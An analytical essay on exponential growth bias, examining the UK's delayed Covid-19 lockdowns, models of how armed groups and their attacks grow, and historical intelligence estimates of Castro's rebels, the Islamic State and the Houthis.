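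Autumn 2020 is a useful test because most of the excuses for delay had gone. The UK government had better data and the experience of the spring, and scientists had predicted a second wave. Many of its advisers wanted a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but it did not impose one in late September or early October, and England entered a second lockdown on 5 November. A week earlier, in a handwritten note on a briefing paper, Johnson complained of the "terrible cost" of restrictions and asked how long they would last. On 5 October the Welsh government was advised to tighten restrictions, but it did not impose a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Governments with similar scientific advice made different choices, which suggests that the delays came more from reluctance to impose restrictions than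 from misunderstanding exponential growth.

### What a week might have changed

Arnold and colleagues estimated what would have happened in England if the government had introduced both the social distancing advice of 17 March and the lockdown of 24 March a week earlier. They divided the epidemic into three periods. The number of new cases was multiplied each day by about 1.21 in the first period, 1.06 in the second and 0.96 in the third. They then made the second and third periods start seven days earlier and simulated the epidemic 100,000 times.

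| Estimate for England, to 1 June 2020 | Measures as introduced | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 158,000 | 41,000 | 10,000 |
| Hospital deaths | 28,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| All deaths | 46,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

Acting a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74% and prevented about 34,000 deaths. It would also have shortened the lockdown, because daily cases would have fallen to their actual level of 1 June after 35 days instead of 69.

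The result comes almost entirely from removing a week of fast growth. Cases that grow by a factor of 1.21 a day multiply by 3.8 in a week, so removing that week leaves 74% fewer cases. The simulations add a range of uncertainty, but the central estimate depends on the assumption that the same measures would have slowed the epidemic as much a week earlier.

Arnold and colleagues may be wrong to attribute every change in growth to government policy. In their best-fitting models, growth first slows between 20 and 23 March, only three to six days after the social distancing advice. If a measure takes at least nine days to affect the count, as Pellis and colleagues found, some of the slowdown must have had an earlier cause, such as the self-isolation advice of 13 March or people's own caution. Introducing the later measures sooner would not have brought that part of the slowdown forward. People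 might also have been less willing to comply before they saw hospitals filling up.

The estimate of deaths is weaker than the estimate of cases. Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths would fall in the same proportion as confirmed cases. But many people died in care homes, where infection spread partly because of poor protective equipment and the transfer of patients from hospitals. An earlier lockdown would have done less to address these problems. Arnold and colleagues consider their figure of about 21,000 fewer hospital deaths more reliable than their total of 34,000.

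An earlier lockdown could also have postponed some deaths instead of preventing them, as the government's modellers feared, because fewer people would have been immune in the autumn. A calculation that stops on 1 June leaves out any such later deaths. But delay helped more than the modellers had assumed, because Britain began vaccinating in December 2020.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reached a smaller figure in November 2025. In her statement accompanying the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000, by 1 July 2020. The Inquiry's figure refers to a lockdown on or just after 16 March, when the government actually issued its advice (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*), but Arnold and colleagues moved the advice earlier as well, so in their scenario the government starts to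 act about a week sooner than in the Inquiry's.

Some of those involved disagreed about whether the delay mattered. John Edmunds, a modeller on SAGE, said in June 2020 that it had led to many deaths, and Ferguson said that locking down a week earlier could have halved the death toll. Hancock replied that the government had made the right decisions at the right time. When the Inquiry asked Johnson whether government decisions had led to more excess deaths, he said he wasn't sure. The exact number is uncertain, but a week's delay during such fast growth very probably caused thousands of deaths.

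Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late" and February 2020 a "lost month". She concluded that earlier advice to isolate and keep apart might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. But she rejected the view that the governments were wrong to impose a lockdown once they had let infections rise so far.

The explanations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* include too little testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. By 13 March, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than the government had thought. Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, found that governments failed to appreciate the urgency. That finding fits exponential growth bias, but it fits a wrong estimate of the doubling time or misplaced confidence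 equally well. She also stressed that officials had to make decisions under extreme pressure and, at first, without access to data.

### Small counts in other countries

Teichman and Zamir note that President Donald Trump repeatedly pointed to the low number of confirmed US cases early in the pandemic. On 26 February 2020, he told a White House briefing that the country's 15 cases would be close to zero within a couple of days.

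Trump predicted that the count of 15 cases would shrink, so his error was not a failure to compound, although it looks like a classic case of someone misled by a small count. He may have believed that officials had found and isolated nearly everyone with the virus, in which case he had both the count and the growth rate wrong. He may also have wanted to reassure the public. According to a study that Teichman and Zamir quote, health experts, intelligence agencies and economic advisers had all given warnings, so he did not have to infer the danger from 15 cases.

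New York City's mayor also had clear advice, but Teichman and Zamir report that he postponed closing the schools until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. They cite a simulation in which the city would have had about 41,000 cases by the end of May if social distancing had begun a week earlier, and 1.4 million if it had begun a week later. The actual number was 203,000. A threat to resign would be an unusual way to correct a misjudgment of exponential growth, so the mayor was more likely weighing the advice against the disruption.

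Other governments acted while their case counts were still small. India declared a national lockdown on 24 March with 434 confirmed cases, and South Africa's began on 27 March with 927. Italy had 7,375 when it announced its lockdown on 9 March. If cases had been doubling every three days in all three countries and each had detected the same share of them, India would have acted about 12 days earlier in its epidemic than Italy, and South Africa about 9 days earlier.

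These lockdowns show that governments can act when case counts are low, but they don't show that Indian and South African officials understood compounding better than American officials did. By late March, everyone had seen what happened in Italy, while American officials in February had little evidence beyond the reports from China and the first outbreaks elsewhere. Governments with fewer hospital beds also had more to fear from waiting. No country detected every infection, so 434 confirmed cases could have meant a much larger epidemic.

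Pellis and colleagues wrote at the end of March that acting early might have substantially improved both countries' chances of containing the virus. It was too soon to know, and they acknowledged the social and personal harm. India's prime minister had already asked for forgiveness for the hardship. An early lockdown isn't automatically right, because a government that locks down at 434 cases causes most of the same harm as one that locks down at 7,375, and may have to keep the lockdown in place for longer if it cannot eliminate the virus.

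### Does the bias explain the delay?

Teichman and Zamir argue that people's failure to grasp exponential growth was "in all likelihood" one reason countries responded late. Their evidence is that governments were slow even though experts had warned them, and that experiments show the bias in ordinary people. They also quote Howard Kunreuther and Paul Slovic, who believe decision-makers ignored the virus in January and February because they failed to see how fast it could spread.

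But any of the four reasons for an underestimate would lead to a late response, so the delay is not evidence for one in particular. Expert warnings count somewhat against the bias, because an official who has a correct projection doesn't need to make one, though the bias could still help lead the official to doubt the projection or intuitively discount it. In Britain, the wrong doubling time, the lack of tests and the deliberate wait are all documented, while a minister's failure to account for compounding is only a possibility. The bias may have had more influence through voters, since correcting it in experiments slightly increased support for restrictions.

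Teichman and Zamir propose that governments rely less on politicians' intuition and more on structured decisions, with expert bodies that use data and mathematical models. They don't want experts to replace elected governments, because decisions about a pandemic also involve liberty, the economy and the distribution of wealth. Their example is Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises on limits for greenhouse gas emissions while ministers and parliament make the final decisions. They also want courts to be slower to strike down strict early measures as disproportionate when a threat still looks negligible.

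They see Britain's change of course in March 2020 as an example of what models can do. In their account, the government gave up its preference for waiting after modellers at Imperial College London published a report on the catastrophic consequences of inaction. Engelmann and colleagues give a less favourable account, in which the government had relied on models throughout, including while defending the delay. Weeks before the report, the modellers had already calculated about 520,000 deaths. By mid-March, journalists and outside scientists were openly attacking the strategy, and the modellers drastically revised their projections during that crisis.

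Britain already had much of what Teichman and Zamir recommend. SAGE was an expert body with direct access to the government, and its models were free of exponential growth bias. But they assumed a doubling time of five days, which was too long, so their forecasts were far too low. Teichman and Zamir accept that small differences between models can produce very different predictions and that models can contain their makers' assumptions. In Britain, a group of experts shared the mistaken assumption, which made it look more reliable than it was.

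A model-based process therefore also needs a routine for detecting errors in its estimated growth rate. Pellis and colleagues call for agreed standards for analysing the first data in an epidemic, and for open data so that rival groups can check each other's estimates. Scientific journals were slow to provide this check. One took a month to review their paper in spring 2020 and then rejected it as insufficiently novel, although the longer doubling times still dominated the literature a year later.

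Comparing each week's forecast with the next week's figures would probably have exposed the error sooner. Cases grow 2.4-fold in a week if they double every 5.5 days, and fivefold if they double every three. A forecast that assumed 5.5 days when the true figure was three would therefore have been too low by a factor of two after one week. Changes in testing could have explained some of that gap in confirmed cases, but they would have been a much weaker explanation for the same gap in intensive care numbers.

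## Whether armed groups grow by compounding

An epidemic compounds because each infected person can infect others. Armed groups may not grow this way. If a group gains the same number of fighters every month, an official who projects its growth in a straight line will be right. Exponential growth bias can mislead officials about an armed group only if the group grows faster as it gets larger.

### Feedback loops and the forces that stop them

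The simplest feedback loop is recruitment. If each member brings in others at a constant rate, and members die, desert or go to prison at a lower constant rate, the group grows exponentially. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012) suggests that attacks drive this loop. An attack makes the group better known, some of the people who hear about it join, and the larger group can carry out more attacks.

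Success can also bring weapons and money. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025) argues that new rural rebel groups use small attacks to gain the weapons they lack. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, add that foreign governments prefer to back groups that have already shown some strength. The American rebels' victory at Saratoga, for example, helped persuade France to support them. A group that captures a town may be able to tax it and pay more fighters. Government soldiers who expect the rebels to win may also change sides.

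But not all of these loops produce exponential growth. Suppose a group's strength depends on the area it holds, and it can expand only along the edge of that area. The edge grows with the square root of the area, so the area grows as the square of time, as the Ebola outbreaks did in some West African districts. Defections may be even less regular, because a whole unit can change sides in a day and no others may follow for months.

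Other forces slow growth or stop it. The government fights back, willing recruits become scarce, and a large group may assign members to politics or social services instead of fighting. Foreign help for rebels can also prompt foreign help for the government. In Angola's civil war, according to Rubin and Malone, American and South African support for the UNITA rebels triggered Soviet and Cuban support for the government, which roughly preserved the balance between them.

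Rubin and Malone's data show how hard it is to confirm even one of these loops. About 52% of the groups with a foreign sponsor went on to fight a civil war, compared with 10% of those without one. This gap doesn't establish that sponsorship fuels growth, because sponsors tend to choose groups that already have experienced fighters or a political wing, and such groups are more likely to escalate anyway. Rubin and Malone conclude that sponsorship adds little to predictions once a group's other characteristics are known. The data also don't record whether the sponsorship began before or after the war did.

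### Why attacks speed up

Clauset and Gleditsch turned the recruitment loop into a simple model. An organisation starts as one cell of η people. Each cell carries out an attack about every τ days, and each attack brings in ν recruits, who form new cells. An organisation with s members therefore carries out s/(ητ) attacks a day and grows at the rate

ds/dt = (ν/(ητ)) × s

If each cell attacks every 100 days and each attack brings in enough recruits for a fifth of a new cell, the organisation grows exponentially, by 0.2% a day, and doubles in about 347 days. Attacks become more frequent because there are more cells, though each cell still attacks every 100 days. The model omits the government's response by design.

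Membership rises by the same number after every attack, so the delay between attack number k and the next one shrinks roughly as 1/k. Clauset and Gleditsch tested this prediction on a database of attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008. The median delay was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. They fitted the formula

typical delay = constant × k^(−β)

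and Clauset and Gleditsch estimated β at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1, as the model predicts.

The medians fit the model less well than this estimate suggests. If delays shrank as 1/k, they would fall 25-fold between the first attack and the 25th, but the median fell only sixfold, which corresponds to a β of about 0.55. Part of the difference arises because the database records only the day of each attack, so no delay can be shorter than one day. Even with this limit, the fitted model implies a fall of about 14-fold.

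Changes in the database's coverage are a smaller problem. The database covered mainly international attacks until 1998 and then added domestic ones, which could make older groups' attacks seem to speed up. But the attacks of groups that first struck in 1998 or later sped up at least as much, with a β of 1.3.

More seriously, Clauset and Gleditsch did not track any group's membership over time. For 80 groups they had experts' rough estimates of maximum size, such as 100 to 1,000 members, and the larger groups tended to have shorter delays between attacks. This supports the idea that size limits the number of attacks, but one estimate per group can't show whether the group grew exponentially.

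### Fatal days in Afghanistan and Iraq

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, found a similar pattern in two wars. They used public records of coalition soldiers killed in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, in both cases until summer 2010. For each province, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one soldier and measured the intervals between them. They then fitted the same kind of formula,

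nth interval = first interval × n^(−β)

The values of β varied widely around 0.5. Provinces with a long first interval tended to have a higher β, so their attacks sped up more. In Afghanistan this relationship was strong enough for Johnson and colleagues to predict later fatal days in a province from its first interval alone. They report that even their worst prediction had the right order of magnitude.

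The fitting method may produce part of this relation. When a line is fitted to scattered points on a logarithmic graph, an error that raises the line's starting point usually makes the line steeper too. Provinces would then seem to follow a common rule even if some of the differences between them were noise.

Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as an arms race in which the insurgents' lead over the army is equally likely to rise or fall at each step. After n steps, the lead's typical size is proportional to the square root of n. They assume that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, which gives a β of 0.5. If the army fails to adapt at all, β rises to 1 or more, and if it adapts well, β falls towards zero. Because the theory allows almost any acceleration, the observed spread of β values is only a weak test of it.

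In this theory, attacks can become more frequent without the insurgency gaining fighters. The same is true if insurgents learn from experience. In Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson compares the pattern to the learning curves of manufacturers, who become faster the more they produce. Clauset and Gleditsch object that a race through an abstract space is hard to check, and argue that the number of fighters determines how often attacks occur. Researchers who find similar curves therefore disagree about whether anything is compounding.

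The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique of the version published in *Science*, objects to the study's choice of data. The study counted about 440 fatal attacks with improvised bombs in Afghanistan, although the coalition's records list at least 21,000 such bombs that exploded or were discovered. In Iraq it counted about 1,200 out of 86,000. The critique also faults the theory for leaving out civilians, whose support both sides are fighting for.

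Counting only 2% of the bombs would not distort the growth rate if that share stayed constant, but the share probably changed as the army introduced better-armoured vehicles and the insurgents built different bombs. Johnson (2011) replied in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* that the critics' arguments were fundamentally flawed, and described a model in which civilians can join the insurgents.

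In Iraq the trend eventually reversed, and the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the US troop "surge". Johnson and colleagues point out that more soldiers meant more targets, so the number of targets alone can't explain the pattern. An analyst who had extended the earlier curve would have missed the reversal.

### Power laws and exponential growth

Both formulas are power laws that relate delays to the number of past attacks, not to time. To forecast how many attacks will happen by a given date, an analyst has to add up the delays. If the first interval is τ₁ and β is 1, the nth attack after the first comes after roughly τ₁ ln n days, so the number of attacks grows exponentially with time. If β is 0.5, it comes after roughly 2τ₁√n days, and the number grows only as the square of time.

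The table shows what this means for a group whose first interval is 100 days, if every later interval follows the formula exactly.

| β | Growth in the total number of attacks | Further attacks by day 250 | Further attacks by day 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | exponential | 6 | 82 |

If β is above 1, the formula implies infinitely many attacks within a finite time, so it cannot hold indefinitely. Clauset and Gleditsch estimated a β of 1.7 for religious groups, from only 17 groups and with a standard error of 0.5. They expect the feedback to stop eventually, and report that the most experienced groups level off at about one attack a day or a week.

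The values of β found in Afghanistan and Iraq therefore mostly imply growth that accelerates but does not compound. In a province with a β of 0.5, the number of attacks would grow quadratically, so a forecast that doubled it at regular intervals would soon be far too high.

An official watching a single group could rarely tell which row of the table applied, because delays vary so much. In Clauset and Gleditsch's model, a delay one standard deviation longer than typical is about ten times the typical length. If one group's delays varied as much as those in the whole sample, an estimate of β from its first ten intervals would have a standard error of about 1, too large to distinguish a steady pace from exponential growth.

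Because of long pauses, attacks also come later than forecasts based on typical delays. If the delay between attacks fell smoothly from 124 days to 35, the 12th attack would come less than two years after the first, but the median group that reached 12 attacks took 4.4 years. For the four groups with the most attacks in the database (FARC, the Taliban, ETA and Hamas), the median was 8.5 years, and the first 12 attacks made up less than 4% of each group's total.

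### Most groups fail early

Studies of how attacks speed up provide little information about groups that never get started. For *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis looked for every rebel group formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that left almost no trace. She found 16, of which only four became a viable threat to the government. The other 12 could not hold a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the army destroyed them or drove them across a border.

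The groups started out much alike, as small bands with few weapons. Lewis argues that their survival depended mainly on whether local people kept their secret, because even a weak army can destroy a small group if just a few informers reveal its location. New rebels therefore try to win small, easy victories and spread rumours about their strength. These rumours travel best through the family networks typical of ethnically homogeneous areas, where Lewis finds that new groups are more likely to survive.

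*Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* argues that new rural groups benefit from keeping their violence anonymous, because the government may then mistake them for ordinary criminals. A group that hides its attacks can still capture weapons, but it can't use publicity from the attacks to recruit strangers. The loop in which attacks attract recruits, who then make more attacks possible, may start only once the group is strong enough to reveal itself. In that case, its early growth rate would be a poor guide to its later one.

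Larger datasets also suggest that serious escalation is uncommon, although they define it differently.

| Source | Groups covered | Measure of escalation | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 16 in Uganda since 1986 | became a viable threat | 25% |
| Rubin and Malone | 1,274 pairings of a group and a government, 1970–2012 | at least 25 battle deaths in a year | 20.4% |
| Rubin and Malone | the same | at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 6.1% |
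| Clauset and Gleditsch | 910 terrorist groups, 1968–2008 | more than ten attacks | 13% or 23% |

Clauset and Gleditsch write that 23% of groups passed ten attacks and that 87% did not, which cannot both be right. The share of all new groups that escalate is probably lower than the worldwide figures, because groups that disbanded before their first attack are unlikely to appear in either dataset.

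Armed groups seem to fail suddenly more often than they shrink. Clauset and Gleditsch found no group whose attacks gradually slowed down over its lifetime, and suggest that the attacks usually just stop. Sudden failures pull down the average growth across all groups. Suppose that every new group doubles in size every six months but has a 10% chance each month of being wiped out. After a year, 28% of the groups survive, each at four times its original size. Counting failed groups as zero, the average size has risen by only 13%. An official could look at that average and conclude that armed groups hardly grow, even though every survivor is compounding.

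### What the standard datasets leave out

Many researchers use data that leave out groups that failed early. The widely used conflict dataset from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (UCDP/PRIO) includes a conflict only once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year. It contains seven of Lewis's 16 Ugandan groups. Correlates of War, another standard dataset, contains only one of them, the Lord's Resistance Army. Lewis found 83 groups in central and eastern Africa, and only 32% of them appear in the UCDP/PRIO data, according to Haakon Gjerløw's review of Lewis's book. Lewis also reviewed 189 articles on the outbreak or recurrence of civil conflict, and 147 of them relied on these datasets or similar ones.

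Leaving out the failures makes small groups look much more dangerous than they usually are. If the seven Ugandan groups in the UCDP/PRIO data include all four that became viable, an analyst using that dataset would conclude that 57% of groups become a serious threat, instead of 25%, and one using Correlates of War would conclude that 100% do.

The same datasets don't show how long successful groups stayed small. The Lord's Resistance Army formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates the start of its conflict to 1993. A history that starts in 1993 leaves out five years when observers could have seen the group while it was small, and makes its rise look more sudden than it was.

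### When the usual forecast is right

An official who predicts that a new armed group will never cause 1,000 battle deaths in a year will be right about 94% of the time. The official needs no theory of growth to make this prediction and expects the group to fade because most others did. This reasoning resembles trend damping and does not show exponential growth bias.

The few exceptions cause much of the harm. Out of 100 typical conflicts in Rubin and Malone's data, about 80 never reach 25 deaths in a year, so the deaths in their worst years add up to fewer than 2,000. For the six largest conflicts, the same total is at least 6,000. Clauset and Gleditsch similarly found that the 131 most active terrorist groups, 14% of the total, carried out 85% of the attacks. Large groups killed more people because they attacked more often. Their individual attacks were no deadlier than those of new groups,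 so even a small group can carry out a massacre.

An armed group's quiet first year is only mildly reassuring. According to *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?*, about 42% of the groups that later fought a large-scale civil war caused fewer than 25 battle deaths in their first year. If the same share applies to all the groups in Rubin and Malone's data that eventually passed 25 deaths in a year, then about one in ten of the groups still below that level after their first year would later pass it, which is half the original risk.

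Under Parag and colleagues' decision model, a 6% chance of a major war justifies acting against a new group only if failing to act when necessary would be more than 15 times as bad as acting needlessly. This condition is easy to meet for a measure with little downside, such as identifying the group's members, but harder to meet for a military crackdown. Clauset and Gleditsch suggest an overwhelming response to a new group's first attack, but warn that some countermeasures may serve the group's own goals.

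## Official assessments of small armed groups that grew fast

To decide whether a crackdown is justified, officials need a rough estimate of a group's size and growth rate. Castro's rebels in Cuba, the Islamic State and the Houthis in Yemen all grew into forces that toppled or threatened governments, and enough figures survive to check whether officials overlooked compounding. A fair check must rely on what officials knew at the time. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that critics who know the outcome exaggerate how well they would have judged the evidence. Most small armed groups fail, so officials who expected these three to fade started from a reasonable assumption.

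### Castro's rebels in Cuba

Fidel Castro landed in eastern Cuba with 82 men on 2 December 1956, intending to overthrow President Fulgencio Batista. Two months later, *Castro-Led Rebels Reported Raiding in East* (Kihss, 1957) quoted two people with an obvious interest in how strong the rebels appeared: an exile leader who said Castro had 500 men, and a Cuban consul general who denied any significant fighting.

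American diplomats did not rely on the Cuban government's version. *Activities Involving Forces of Fidel Castro in Sierra Maestro Mts* (Smith, 1957), an embassy despatch from September 1957, blamed censorship for the lack of accurate information and reported that the army was having more trouble than it admitted. The army's movements also suggested that it was having trouble. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State*, the army withdrew a company of just under 200 men from the area in April 1957, then sent the whole battalion of about 800 in late May. In July the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1957) described support for Castro as widespread throughout Oriente, the easternmost province.

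By April 1958, when Castro declared "total war" on the government, published estimates of his strength differed by a factor of five. Time's *Cuba* counted about 1,000 men in five columns, while Castro claimed 2,000, according to *Rebellion in Cuba*. The New York Times reported an estimate of 5,000 from a town in the war zone. Nine days later it gave a maximum of 2,000 in *Castro's Movement Reported Waning* (1958), which said that Castro's days were numbered. Some of these figures may count only men with rifles, and others may include everyone in the hills.

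The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958) reported on 10 April that a general strike called by Castro had failed the day before. In July, a US consul negotiating with the rebels over kidnapped Americans expressed more concern in an assessment recorded in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* (1958). The CIA gave its own estimate of rebel strength in a memorandum of 3 November, *The Cuban Political Dilemma* (1958).

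| Date | Estimated rebel strength | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| February 1957 | 500 (exile leader) | Cuban consul general: peace rules throughout Cuba |
| July 1957 | none given | CIA: Batista "can weather almost any storm" with the army's support |
| September 1957 | none given | Smith: the army has little chance of ending the rebellion soon |
| February 1958 | 400 (newspaper) | State Department: the battalion of about 800 is still in Oriente |
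| April 1958 | 1,000 to 5,000 (press and Castro) | CIA: Castro may lose prestige |
| July 1958 | up to 20,000 (press) | State Department: the consul thinks "we have underestimated" the movement |
| November 1958 | upwards of 5,000 (CIA) | CIA: the rebels probably cannot seize power in the next few months |

The February 1958 figure comes from *Castro Declares He Will Win Soon* (Bigart, 1958). The July figure comes from The New York Times, which doubted that all 20,000 had adequate weapons.

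The doubling time depends almost entirely on which figures we choose. If the force grew from 82 men at the landing to 5,000 in November 1958, it doubled every 118 days. If we start from the 400 riflemen of February 1958, it doubled every 68 days. If we start from the highest estimate for April, it did not grow at all, and from July it would have shrunk by three-quarters. An analyst with these numbers could not have calculated a growth rate reliable enough to project forward.

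On 24 November 1958, in *The Situation in Cuba*, the American intelligence agencies jointly repeated the CIA's judgement. Batista fled 38 days later, on 1 January 1959.

A correct projection of rebel numbers would have supported the estimate, even though the estimate looks like a failure to see compounding. In April *Castro's Movement Reported Waning* had put the Cuban army at up to 30,000 troops. If the rebels had 5,000 men on 3 November and doubled every 68 days, they would have matched the army in late April 1959, almost six months later. A straight line through the same two figures puts that date in the summer of 1962. An analyst could therefore have said, with or without compounding, that the rebels probably wouldn't win in the next few months.

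The rebels never had to match the army, because it stopped fighting. After Batista fell, Wardlaw named the army's lack of will to fight as the main cause in a State Department review, *Recent Estimative Work on Cuba*. In a memorandum of 3 November, the CIA had already noted worsening morale and suggested that officers might turn against Batista if most of them came to believe that Castro was gaining too much momentum. But it saw little sign that important parts of the military were about to change sides.

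The CIA soon corrected itself, and its analysts could evidently imagine accelerating growth. On 16 December, *Developments in Cuba Since Mid-November* (1958) reported that Batista's position had deteriorated faster than expected, and that without drastic action the war would probably spread "at an ever increasing rate".

One remark in the review does suggest that analysts underestimated how the rebellion's growth could compound. Wardlaw recalls that in November Castro was clearly getting stronger, yet the situation "appeared to be essentially the same as it had been for several months". The analysts may also have been right that, until the army gave way, neither side could defeat the other.

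Missing information was another problem. Wardlaw's division received only 43 of the 196 reports that the FBI had sent to the State Department's Cuban desk that autumn, and thought that more information on American arms shipments might have changed its view of Castro's strength. The CIA depended considerably on the embassy's reporting, according to Pfeiffer's *Official History of the Bay of Pigs Operation* (1979). The agency also focused much of its attention on other questions, such as who controlled Castro and whether he was a Communist.

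Reluctance to act is a weaker explanation for the American estimate. According to minutes of the National Security Council (1958), the CIA's director warned on 30 October that elections were probably impossible in Oriente and other areas under Castro's control. On 18 and 19 November, a few days before the joint estimate, officials from the CIA and the State Department were already planning to persuade Batista to hand power to a military junta. Their envoy, the businessman William Pawley, proposed this to Batista on 11 December, and Batista refused. The Cuban government, by contrast, had strong reasons to play the rebellion down, and censored the press to do so.

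### The Islamic State

The group that became the Islamic State was close to defeat in 2010. That June, the American commander in Iraq, General Ray Odierno, said that American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured 34 of its 42 top leaders in about three months. In October 2012 the Associated Press reported, citing Iraqi and American officials, that the group had grown from about 1,000 fighters to 2,500 in a year.

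That is a doubling every nine months. At that rate, the group would have had about 11,500 fighters by June 2014, when it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul. Adding 1,500 fighters a year would have brought it to only 5,000. The CIA's estimate before September 2014 was 10,000, roughly in line with the compounded figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the 2012 figure covered only Iraq, while the CIA's also covered Syria.

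In September 2014 the CIA raised its estimate of IS militants to between 20,000 and 31,500. The gap between those two figures was larger than the entire old estimate. According to Lund (2014), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the explanation was stronger recruitment since June, after the group's victories. But DW's *CIA triples estimate of 'IS' militants* (2014) notes that the new figure came from a fresh review of intelligence, and the Washington Examiner's *CIA* (2014) reports that many outside experts were already using 20,000.

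The revision could therefore reflect growth, a better count or both. If the group had 10,000 fighters in early June and reached the new range three months later, it was doubling every 54 to 90 days. If the outside experts had been right all along and the low end of the range was correct, it may not have grown that summer. A historian who fits an exponential curve to the two estimates is assuming that the first one was accurate.

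Even the higher estimate may have been too low. Rempfer points out in *Low Aim or Intel Failure* that by July 2017 an American general was claiming 60,000 to 70,000 dead Islamic State followers, about twice the CIA's upper figure of 31,500. The claim may be exaggerated, and the dead include people who joined after 2014. If the CIA's figure was right in September 2014 and the group had no members left by July 2017, it would have needed 28,500 to 38,500 recruits in between to lose that many. A death toll far above a group's estimated size can mean that the original count was too low, or that the group replaced its losses quickly.

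Not all American officials dismissed the group while it was small. In February 2014 Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that it would probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria that year. A month earlier, in an interview with The New Yorker that touched on the fall of Fallujah, President Barack Obama had compared local jihadist groups to a junior varsity team. The comparison looked poor in hindsight, but Obama was distinguishing groups that fought over local territory from those able to attack the United States, not predicting how large they would grow. He had also withdrawn American troops from Iraq in 2011 and had political reasons not to send them back, though the remark alone can't show whether these influenced his assessment.

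James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, gave an explanation much like Wardlaw's in September 2014. He told the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius that the agencies had underestimated the Islamic State and overestimated the Iraqi army, whose collapse in the north he had not foreseen. He, too, thought the hard part was predicting the will to fight. The count of the group's fighters was poor, Flynn's warning was sound but included no numbers, and the sudden change in June came largely from the Iraqi army's collapse. None of these statements shows an official extending a sound count in a straight line.

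### The Houthis in Yemen

The best-known figures for the Houthis' size come from the UN's *Letter dated 11 October 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2024). The ABC News report *Iran's help has transformed Yemen's Houthi rebels into a potent military force* summarises them as 30,000 fighters in 2015, 220,000 in 2022 and 350,000 in 2024.

| Period | Fighters gained per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
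|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2022 | 27,000 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 2022 to 2024 | 65,000 | 26% | 3.0 years |

The annual gain more than doubled while the percentage growth fell, so on these figures the force grew faster than linearly but a little slower than exponentially. In 2022, linear extrapolation from the first period would have predicted 274,000 fighters for 2024, which is 22% too low, and compounding would have predicted 389,000, 11% too high. When a group takes years to double, exponential growth bias can add little error to a two-year forecast.

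L'Orient Today's *Houthis get unprecedented foreign military support* quotes the panel as saying that it could not independently verify the number of new recruits. If the Houthis had 250,000 fighters in 2024, their doubling time since 2022 was almost 11 years instead of three. An armed group that wants to frighten its enemies also has a reason to inflate its numbers, so officials might have overestimated the group's growth rather than underestimated it.

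The growth may not have come from a feedback loop, either. The Houthis seized the capital, Sana'a, in September 2014 and have since governed much of Yemen's population. A governing group can recruit through schools and local officials and take over units of the old army. If it enlists as many people each year as its administration can process, it will grow roughly linearly until the administration expands.

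The panel's series begins after the fall of Sana'a, so it doesn't cover how officials judged the Houthis while they were small. In a speech on 10 September 2014, Obama presented Yemen as a place where the United States had successfully pursued its strategy against terrorists, by which he meant al-Qaeda's local branch. The Houthis took the capital 11 days later. The speech suggests that the American government was watching a different group, which is a simpler failure than misjudging how fast the Houthis were growing.

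Counts of fighters also don't measure much of what made the Houthis dangerous. The panel says Iranian weapons and training transformed them from a local group with limited capabilities into a powerful military organisation that can operate far beyond its own territory. An accurate forecast of their manpower would not have predicted that they could disrupt shipping in the Red Sea.

### How routine reporting can hide growth

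Security officials may still be prone to exponential growth bias, even though these cases do not demonstrate it. Experiments on the bias have mostly tested students and members of the public. No well-known experiment has tested intelligence analysts or other security officials, although an obscure or classified one may exist.

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the standard work on how analysts misjudge evidence, collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes it as an attempt to interpret general findings about human judgement for intelligence analysts. Heuer's book therefore gives reasons to expect certain errors in an intelligence agency, but it does not measure how badly analysts extrapolate growth.

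Heuer argues that people who receive information a little at a time are slow to notice gradual change. In one experiment he describes, people viewed a series of drawings in which a man's face slowly turns into a woman's figure. Those who started with the face kept seeing it long after a newcomer would have seen the woman. An analyst who follows a rebel group day by day is in a similar position, because every report looks much like the one before.

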